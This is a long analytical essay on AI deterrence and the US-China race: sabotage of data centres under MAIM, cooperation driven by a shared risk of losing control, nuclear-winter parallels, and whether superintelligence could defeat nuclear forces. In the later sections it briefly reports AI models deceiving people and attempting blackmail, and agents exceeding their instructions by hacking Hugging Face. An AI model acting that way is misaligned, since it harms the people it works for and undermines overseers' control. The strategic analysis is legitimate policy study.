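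A vague line does less harm when the forbidden act is unusual and easy to recognise. Blacking out the whole United States would cross the American line, wherever it lies. Automated AI research is different because companies move towards it in the course of ordinary business, often with their government's encouragement. MIRI would therefore put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily, and states would have more time to respond. But the restriction would delay useful AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to avoid much of that delay by acting only against destabilising projects.

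### Could sabotage stop a project?

Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Project Rainier, which Amazon built in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). In March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such buildings are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

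But it is easier to damage a data centre than to stop a country from developing AI. The Iranian attacks hit facilities in small Gulf states and did not end anyone's AI programme. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. According to MIRI, developers watch a model's training closely and can return to a saved version if something spoils it. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises that simulate an AI rivalry between the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other and then continued development more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes did not halt development in the exercises he had seen, though he notes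 the sample is small.

Delaying a project through sabotage may not be enough to deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having rivals sabotage it. Since the programme is lost either way, the state may as well try to finish it.

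A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a project. Suppose the project costs 100 and its success would be worth 1,000. Going ahead is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of success is above 10%, so rivals must be able to stop the project at least 90% of the time. If success would be worth 10,000, they must be able to stop it at least 99% of the time. A more decisive advantage from superintelligence therefore gives rivals more reason to threaten sabotage, but also requires that sabotage to be more reliable. Less reliable sabotage might still deter cautious leaders, as MIRI acknowledges, because they would hate to waste a vast investment or provoke a war.

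Rivals who could not promise such reliable sabotage would have to threaten further harm. With a prize of 10,000 and sabotage that works 90% of the time, the project still has an expected profit of 900. To cancel that profit, rivals would have to add a guaranteed punishment of at least 900, perhaps by attacking ports or power stations. For this reason, MIRI expects MAIM to shift towards punishment, which it considers much more dangerous than denial.

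Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced at all costs. That state would have to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research. It would also have reason to avoid the riskiest methods, if those were most likely to provoke an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A delay caused by sabotage could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but it could do harm if the developers skipped safety tests to make up the lost time.

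The two dangers also call for different kinds of sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may well prevent one state from dominating the other. But it does nothing to prevent an accident, and probably makes one more likely, because two states would then be running a system that one of them might already have been unable to control.

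### Would a state carry out the threat?

A government that attacked American data centres would have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney say that a 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would presumably be worse. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of sabotage would not restrain them. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American stance on cyberattacks as evidence that deterrence can work without exact red lines. But if that stance deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, which would make MAIM's threat of sabotage less credible.

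Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change. Training an AI model is now seen as normal business, and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. The two expect governments that grasp the danger to start treating a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. That may happen, but a threat that depends on it is not yet very credible. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine today because the saboteur need not justify it in public, but it is also less likely than open force to stop a well-run project.

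Such a change of attitude would bring its own risk. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states might go to war over AGI. According to a passage quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders would need to believe much the same things to take MAIM's threats seriously. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way, and reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. While that remains true, MAIM will have little deterrent effect, and leaders will have little reason to start a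 preventive war.

The last stage of a race could be the most dangerous. Mazarr notes that if a state completed superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might be able to block the attack. Its developers would then want to rush the final months, when careful testing would matter most, and the rival would want to strike before those months ended.

### More than two states

Most of the debate is about the United States and China, but other states could make the same threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a developer's allies to be alarmed by a recursion, because they would suffer from a loss of control too. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A state also doesn't need advanced AI to make threats. Help Net Security reports that Iran also threatened to strike a $30 billion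 data centre in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, a venture involving OpenAI, but did not do so.

A developer facing several possible saboteurs has more reason to hold back, but more governments could also make a mistake. If each of five states had an independent 5% chance of wrongly attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful attack that year would be about 23%. The developer would also have to satisfy the most nervous of them. MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur beforehand, but a victim that wanted revenge would have to identify its attacker, and with five suspects it could easily choose the wrong one.

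States could reduce these risks by forming a coalition to enforce a common limit, instead of each acting on its own suspicions. They could share intelligence and question one another's conclusions before anyone attacked. MIRI notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, with participating states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. But an air strike on a nuclear-armed state that refused to join would carry much the same risk of escalation whether a coalition or a single state launched it.

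### Enforcing an agreement or replacing one

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as a route to cooperation. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage could provide a way to stop them, and frightened states might accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. This fits Jervis's account of when rivals cooperate, because a state that can disable a secret project loses less if its rival cheats, and the rival gains less by cheating.

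Sabotage is easier to justify once states have an agreement. If two governments have banned a certain kind of training and inspectors find one of them doing it, the other can point to a rule that both accepted. The accused government can also shut the project down and invite the inspectors back. Without an agreement, one state might attack based on secret intelligence about a project that broke no rule, and the victim might respond with sabotage of its own.

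*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, shows how sabotage could take the place of cooperation. It first models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. An agreement between them would therefore have to prevent sabotage.

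Two other RAND proposals would make sabotage less tempting instead of threatening it. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development, and protect or disperse their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals are closer to the logic of MAD and conflict with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. But protecting a data centre could also make it harder to stop an AI that its owner is about to lose control of. Mazarr would also prepare society to withstand AI accidents, which should help with a damaged power grid but might not help against a superintelligence.

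Even supporters of MAIM regard it as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence they could verify more reliably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, also see such a regime as temporary. If developers need less computing power, or learn to spread it over many small sites, their projects will become harder to find and disable. States would therefore have to reach an agreement while sabotage was still a plausible threat.

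Wang, who co-wrote the original 2025 proposal and was by then Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the danger of losing control in November 2026. In an essay on X, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which is close to what the proposal called a recursion. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) adds that he expects AI to be able to automate its own research soon. In both accounts, he appeals to AI companies to change course and does not discuss what rival governments should threaten. His warning is an executive's judgement and does not prove that control is impossible. If he is right, though, a state that allowed such a recursion would endanger itself as well as its rivals, and would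 have a reason to stop even without a threat of sabotage.

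## The case for cooperation resting on a common loss

A government that expected a runaway AI to wreck its own country would have reason to be careful even if no rival threatened it. Several writers think that two such governments could cooperate while continuing to distrust each other. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm the country that built it as badly as any other.
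2. Winning the race to build such a system gives no protection, because the winner's own system may be the one that escapes.
3. If a rival's system escapes instead, national borders are unlikely to stop it.
4. A government that cares only about its own country therefore wants neither its own developers nor its rival's to lose control.
5. It has reason to hold back if its rival will do the same, and to help its rival avoid an accident.

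The first four steps amount to little more than the claim that a large enough accident would hurt everyone. The fifth step is harder to establish, because a state in Tan's model expects the same catastrophe whatever it does. A common loss can restrain a state only if its own caution makes the catastrophe less likely, perhaps by making its rival more cautious too.

### Why winning may not protect the winner

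Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These people usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, so America cannot let China build it first. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that if it is true, losing control of the system would be both more harmful and more likely.

An AI that could defeat any country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. If American developers lost control of an AI that could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, America's own missiles and submarines would not offer much protection. An AI that only made factories more productive would do less damage if it escaped, but it would not give its owner a decisive advantage either.

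Loss of control would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. The system would have to beat other countries' armies and the best AI they had at the time. If AI improved gradually, rivals could build similar systems, steal the technology or attack the project before it was finished. A decisive lead would therefore probably come from a sudden jump, for instance if AI systems began to improve themselves. Methods that controlled one generation might not work on a much more capable one, and developers would have little time to find new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing money and researchers away from work on control.

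The point about harm is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood is weaker, because AI systems that sped up AI research might also speed up research on controlling AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hoped for something like this in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would use a lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

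Katzke and Futerman make a different objection, that China might attack rather than wait to lose if the American lead were long enough for careful testing. China would have less reason to attack if it still had a good chance of winning, but in such a close race neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. The United States would have both time for testing and peace only if China did not notice the American lead or did not understand what superintelligence could do. They think a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China did not understand what was at stake, it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either.

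They add that a country could win the race and keep control of its AI, yet become much more vulnerable to a coup. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. An American government that raced to protect democracy from China might therefore lose it at home. This risk would restrain leaders who value democracy, but not a leader who expected to control the system and wanted the power.

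These arguments apply only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who, like Mazarr, expects gradual progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, but also less reason to race. Such a person could still want the United States to lead in AI generally, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to that. They think an agreement limiting all AI would probably fail because AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they would restrict only the development of superintelligence.

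### Human survival and national survival

The political scientist Nathan Sears made a more general version of the argument. His *Existential Security* (2020) is about human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. In a later passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he points out that no state can exist without people, so a threat to humanity also threatens the survival of every state. This is awkward for realists, the international relations scholars who hold that states put their own survival first, because their view implies that states should be working hard to remove such threats.

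Sears thought that states could no longer ensure their survival separately. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* describes humanity's ability to destroy itself as a revolution in international politics. Sears called the resulting situation, in which an army cannot protect a country from a danger to all of humanity, "survival interdependence". In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons and argues that states that neglect humanity's survival also undermine the main purpose of national security, their own survival.

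Katzke and Futerman agree with Sears that human extinction would be a disaster for every state, but they disagree that a state concerned with survival must therefore do whatever it takes to prevent it. A government might believe that superintelligence endangers everyone and still build it, if it thought a rival was more likely to destroy the country. Sears's dissertation, summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines why states often fail to protect humanity from such threats. He concluded that great powers put national security first when they fear one another more than they fear the common danger. Which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe.

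Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, disputes that survival is the self-evident goal of states, and notes that nuclear states now seek to survive by threatening total annihilation. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear weapons also give states a stable sense of who they are, which makes them reluctant to disarm. A government that had made leadership in AI a matter of national pride might be equally reluctant to give it up. Sears's argument gives every state a reason for caution, but other motives may outweigh it.

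### How a common loss differs from retaliation

A runaway AI would do its damage whether or not anyone had threatened to retaliate, so most of the conditions for nuclear deterrence don't apply. In particular, no government has to make a threat credible.

A common loss also gives a state reason to make its rival safer. MAD and MAIM both require each side to be able to harm the other, but a government worried about a common loss wants its rival's engineers to keep control of their systems. Rendall and colleagues conclude that every state has an incentive to share good safety methods, and they cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Better Soviet locks made Americans safer because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could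 have killed many of them.

States could share safety methods without a treaty. If American researchers published a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers, Chinese companies would probably adopt it for their own protection. Rendall and colleagues add that sharing such work would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI failed.

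But safety methods for AI may be harder to share than locks for warheads. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. A government that feared a Chinese attack more than a Chinese accident might keep its best methods secret. It would have less reason to hide a warning that a training technique had produced a dangerous system.

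A common loss also restrains leaders only if they believe it could happen. A government cannot safely demonstrate a superintelligence escaping control the way it can demonstrate a missile. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of such a system are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Early success could also make them complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have encouraged governments to assume that deterrence will always work. Each government must also expect the other to take the danger seriously. If American leaders feared losing control but thought Chinese leaders did not, they would expect China to keep racing.

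Even leaders who believe in the danger may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each leaves the cost of caution to the other. Suppose that delaying a new AI system for six months of testing would cost a country $50 billion and prevent expected damage of $80 billion, half of it at home and half in a rival country. The delay would cost the country $10 billion more than it saved at home, so a selfish government would skip it. A rival facing the same choice would skip it too, although each country would be $30 billion better off if both delayed.

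The problem shrinks if the possible loss is large enough. If the same delay prevented $60 billion of expected damage at home, it would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. Each government would still want the other to pay for as much of the safety work as possible.

It is also not enough for most developers to be careful. According to Rendall and colleagues, a 2020 study counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone by releasing it. In safety research, by contrast, one laboratory can invent a method that all the others then use. States facing a common loss are therefore more likely to share cheap and useful safety research than to accept a long delay.

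### Nuclear winter as a parallel

Nuclear winter is the closest nuclear parallel, because a country that launched a large attack could starve even if nobody fired back. Burning cities would send huge amounts of smoke into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so it could stay there for years. The land below would turn cold, dark and dry, and crops would fail. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argue that a war between the United States and Russia could cause this even after the arms reductions the two countries had planned, so an attack by either side could be suicidal.

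Countries that took no part in the war would suffer too. Robock and Toon describe a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. These bombs would have only about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons, but they could make the world colder than it was in the Little Ice Age, between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20 percent for four years and by 10 percent for a decade. *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, by Robock, presents simulations that assume 5 million tonnes of smoke for a war of this kind and 150 million tonnes for one in which the United States and Russia use all their weapons.

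The harm from nuclear winter, like the harm from a runaway AI, would not depend on anyone's decision to punish the attacker. Toon and Robock write in *Climatic Effects of Nuclear Conflict* that Western and Soviet scientists worked jointly on nuclear winter in the 1980s. This is encouraging because it shows that scientists from rival countries can study a common danger together, even during a cold war.

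It is much less clear that nuclear winter has restrained governments, because the superpowers already had good reason to fear retaliation. Robock and several colleagues titled a 2023 article "How nuclear winter has saved the world, so far", but it is hard to tell how much difference the additional danger made. In 2012, almost thirty years after the first studies, Robock and Toon complained that military planners still treated the environmental effects of nuclear war as collateral damage. If the planners had taken self-assured destruction seriously, it would have been central to their plans.

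A common loss is probably less effective at encouraging restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. If a hundred cities burn, the smoke will rise however careful the attacker is, but AI developers can hope that being careful will prevent an accident, and each laboratory may believe it is more careful than the others. There is also less evidence about AI. Predictions of nuclear winter rest on computer models, and scientists still argue over them, but Robock and Toon can compare the models with volcanic eruptions and smoke from forest fires. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, or knows how well the failures of weaker systems predict what one would do.

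The temptation may also be greater with AI, because superintelligence might bring enormous wealth as well as military power, whereas a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate offers little gain. And even a leader who doesn't believe in nuclear winter has to fear the other side's missiles, while one who doesn't believe that AI could escape control may have nothing comparable to fear.

### If defeat seems as bad as extinction

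American officials heard a similar argument long before anyone studied nuclear winter. In 1949, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) quotes their conclusion that the danger to mankind "wholly outweighs any military advantage". President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead a few months later, amid fears that the Soviet Union would build one first.

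The strongest objection to relying on a common loss is that a government may consider defeat as bad as extinction, as Truman's decision illustrates. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that realist theory treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. A government that felt this way would accept some risk of destroying humanity to avoid a larger risk of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control.

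The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. If leaders agreed with Compton, the objection would disappear, but Katzke and Futerman do not assume they would. They argue that a government that fears defeat and extinction equally can avoid both if nobody builds superintelligence. It would therefore build one only if it thought its rival was likely to. This makes the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

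This is a good answer to the objection, but it depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that states mainly seek security. A government that wanted to dominate others might build superintelligence even if it was certain its rival had stopped. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Such a slogan gives a rival reason to worry, though it does not prove that a government would accept a serious risk of extinction to achieve dominance.

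Fear of defeat also makes trust harder to establish. Katzke and Futerman think each side could accept imperfect checks on the other because both would be much better off without a race. But if defeat is as bad as extinction, holding back alone is also extremely dangerous. Like Jervis's starving hunter, a government in that position may want to be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

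## The case that AI is a weapon one state can control

Fear of a shared loss restrains only a government that thinks it might lose control of its AI. Leaders who expect their AI to obey them worry mainly that a rival will build an equally obedient one first. Most people who want the United States to race to superintelligence reason this way. They expect careful developers to keep control and the leading country to gain enormously, and they fear that if democracies hold back, an autocracy will get those gains.

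Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the danger of losing control more seriously than many who share his wish to win. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he considers the argument that an AI will learn to seek power over people because power is useful for almost any task. He replies that this assumes an AI that pursues only one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and he believes that later training mostly selects among these. He admits that models have deceived people and attempted blackmail, and that training them is "more an art than a science". He still thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on developers having time to be careful.

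### What the winner would gain

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), makes the boldest case for the military advantage that superintelligence would give the leading country. He compares superintelligence to the technology that defeated Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a country two years ahead in superintelligence would have weapons at least 20 years ahead of its rival's. He adds that robot factories could also let the leading country produce far more weapons.

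Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the weapon that matters most between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons too, and this claim is the most disputed part of his case.

Both men also fear that a defeat could be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator with an obedient robot army would not depend on them, and AI could search everyone's conversations for signs of disloyalty. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. The possibility of permanent defeat is one reason a government might consider losing as bad as extinction.

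The two men have a financial interest in these views. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These interests don't show that the argument is wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

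### Why restraint might help the rival

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident would also see that falling a few months behind might leave it behind for good. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms treaties of the 1980s, which left the superpowers with thousands of warheads each. A government that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. Schelling likewise found that a miscount matters less when arsenals are large. A treaty that stopped both sides just short of superintelligence would be more like nuclear disarmament, after which even a small secret programme could be decisive.

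Amodei similarly thinks that if every AI company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian governments would continue, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

Many American officials have accepted at least part of this argument. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The Trump administration then promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning. In a May 2026 policy paper (quoted in Backer 2026), Anthropic called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and warned that time to set the terms of the competition was limited. The same month, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that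 policymakers saw AI as "a winner-takes-all race". The administration was by then exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, but in September Trump still declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

It is less clear that China is running the same race. Scott Kennedy, Mehta's colleague, told the newspaper that the Chinese see several races and care most about using AI in factories, humanoid robots and internet-connected devices. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubted that China had chosen to fall behind, since its leading laboratories complain that they lack computing power. Both could be right. If China cannot win this race, it has good reason to say that it prefers another, and it might change its mind if it got more chips.

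If the United States holds back, China will get superintelligence first only if it is trying to build it and can. Otherwise, the United States could slow down at little risk. An American race might also persuade China to start racing, since the argument for racing applies equally to China. A Chinese official who read that a coalition of democracies should seek military superiority through AI would have an obvious reason to want China to build superintelligence first.

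### Using a lead to make AI safer

Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that winning is also the safest course. Aschenbrenner expects developers may have to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to research on controlling AI. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Its leaders would probably skip the pause if they believed a few months could decide everything.

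He would also use the lead to end the race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He hopes the offer would also dissuade them from a last attempt at sabotage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a similar "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and block its rivals' access to them. The coalition would pressure its adversaries with military superiority and offer them access to the benefits of AI, until they were better off giving up the competition. Both men have in mind the early nuclear age, when the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology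 and sought limits on the spread of weapons.

By 2026, Amodei was describing a more modest plan, in which democracies would refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This might delay China by a few years at most, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully while still staying comfortably ahead.

A national lead does not necessarily give individual companies time to slow down, however. An American laboratory two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of another American laboratory, and will lose customers if it pauses. Amodei would solve this by applying the same rules to all companies in democracies. But he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected both the rules and the export controls he wants. Without the rules, the United States could have a long lead but no practical way to use it to improve safety.

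The lead may also be easy to steal. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could take their most important methods, or even a finished model. A thief that took fewer precautions might then reach superintelligence before the laboratory it robbed. Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. In April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, a White House office accused Chinese actors of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale" and of deliberately stripping out safeguards, though it did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the campaign. Such copying would shorten the American lead and leave a less careful developer with a nearly equal system.

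The deal at the end of the race has a different weakness, which is that a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise of non-interference whenever it liked. Chinese leaders would know this while they still had a chance to sabotage the American project. Fearon remarks, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, it would make little sense to race for it, because people could not safely trust even their own government with such power. China would find the American promise easier to believe if China kept a nuclear deterrent that could punish a breach, but then the American advantage would not be decisive.

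A lead is therefore useful for safety only if developers slow down, theft doesn't erase it, and the rival doesn't attack. These conditions could all hold for a while, especially if chip restrictions kept China behind without looking like preparations for conquest. They are much harder to meet if the leader announces that it seeks dominance.

### How states already use AI

Amodei reports that attackers have already carried out large-scale AI-led cyberattacks, including for state-sponsored espionage. Anthropic disclosed one such campaign in November 2025, in which hackers linked to a state had used the company's own model. A state can evidently get an AI to do useful hostile work without winning an AI race or even building the model. But the hackers relied on a foreign company that could detect them and cut off their access, so their control was not very secure. Spying is also a weak test of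 control, because a hacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again or choose another target, while a country attacking its rival's nuclear forces would have only one attempt.

In 2026, officials and people in the industry regarded Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. According to the Los Angeles Times, they believed it could break into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems. Their alarm is evidence of what the model could do, and the restriction shows that Anthropic could still choose who used it. Neither shows how reliably the model would follow orders in a real conflict, and the newspaper called it unpredictable as well as powerful.

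Armies use AI too, though often in supporting roles. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces. Amodei expects swarms of autonomous drones to become a formidable army, but says most of the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. The success of these drones shows that a state can win battles with partly automated weapons, but it is little evidence of whether a general could control a system that planned the whole campaign. Anthropic supplies AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its allies, and The Decoder mentions a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These customers presumably expect the system to be useful and manageable, but a contract does not show how well it performs.

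China has used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, as Amodei points out. The Uyghurs have no means of retaliating, and the state keeps control easily because the software helps officials watch people and the officials decide what to do.

People control these systems partly because they can still check much of the work and step in when something goes wrong. This would be much harder with a superintelligence, whose plans they might not understand. Even some of today's agents have exceeded their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face. The record therefore supports a limited version of the racing argument, in which states gain real advantages from AI well short of superintelligence. It gives much weaker support to the claim that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it.

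### Could AI find every submarine and missile?

Even if the winner keeps control of its AI, it would still have to destroy a nuclear rival's weapons before launch or stop them afterwards. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both. Better sensors and analysis might locate even the quietest submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones might slip into the rival's territory and sabotage whatever weapons they found. Amodei is less confident, but he suggests that AI might also manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks the stakes are too high to assume that none of this would work.

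Fearon replies that a disarming strike has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. To be 99% sure of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each. The chances might not be independent, since a new sensor could reveal every submarine or none. The attacker could check whether the sensor works in peacetime by quietly tracking the fleet. But it could not rehearse destroying all the submarines, launchers and bombers at once, so its leaders would have to trust a simulation.

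The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer, and that decoys make the task harder still. Some other defences are simple. No AI can predict a route that a commander chooses by tossing a coin in private. Crews can disconnect control systems from outside networks and use code tables printed on paper. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

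A perfect missile defence looks even harder. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would help, but the attacker can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. According to Fearon, worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances underwater. He adds that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

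### Whether the defender would have time

The best reply to Fearon is that countermeasures might come too late. If superintelligence gave its owner the ability to launch a disarming strike within a few months, the rival might still be planning its decoys. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking and a limited number of drones might be enough for the leader to win even before it had rebuilt its armed forces.

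But the leader would also need time. Fearon emphasises how much work it takes to turn a brilliant design into a working weapon, including building factories, testing equipment, training units and settling thousands of disputes between organisations with different interests. AI could speed up some of this, though an army of robots would itself have to be built. The defender can begin many countermeasures now, without advanced AI. Amodei agrees that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against a very powerful AI.

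Fearon accepts that there might be nothing anyone could do if an AI could brainwash a country's leaders. But he considers this fanciful, and thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful than to make them all obey one master. His broader complaint is that if people can credit superintelligence with any power they like, no policy can be shown to be safe or unsafe. This is a fair objection to treating a decisive advantage as a settled fact, but it does not show that such an advantage is impossible.

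Amodei has a better objection, which does not depend on finding submarines. An attacker might use drones, surveillance and propaganda to take over a country gradually, without giving it an obvious moment to launch its missiles. Or the attacker might bet that no government would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. The danger is real for a remote island or a disputed border, but the argument is less convincing for the conquest of a whole country. That country's leaders would have far more at stake than the attacker and could raise the risk of nuclear war in steps, so the attacker would have to be very sure they were bluffing.

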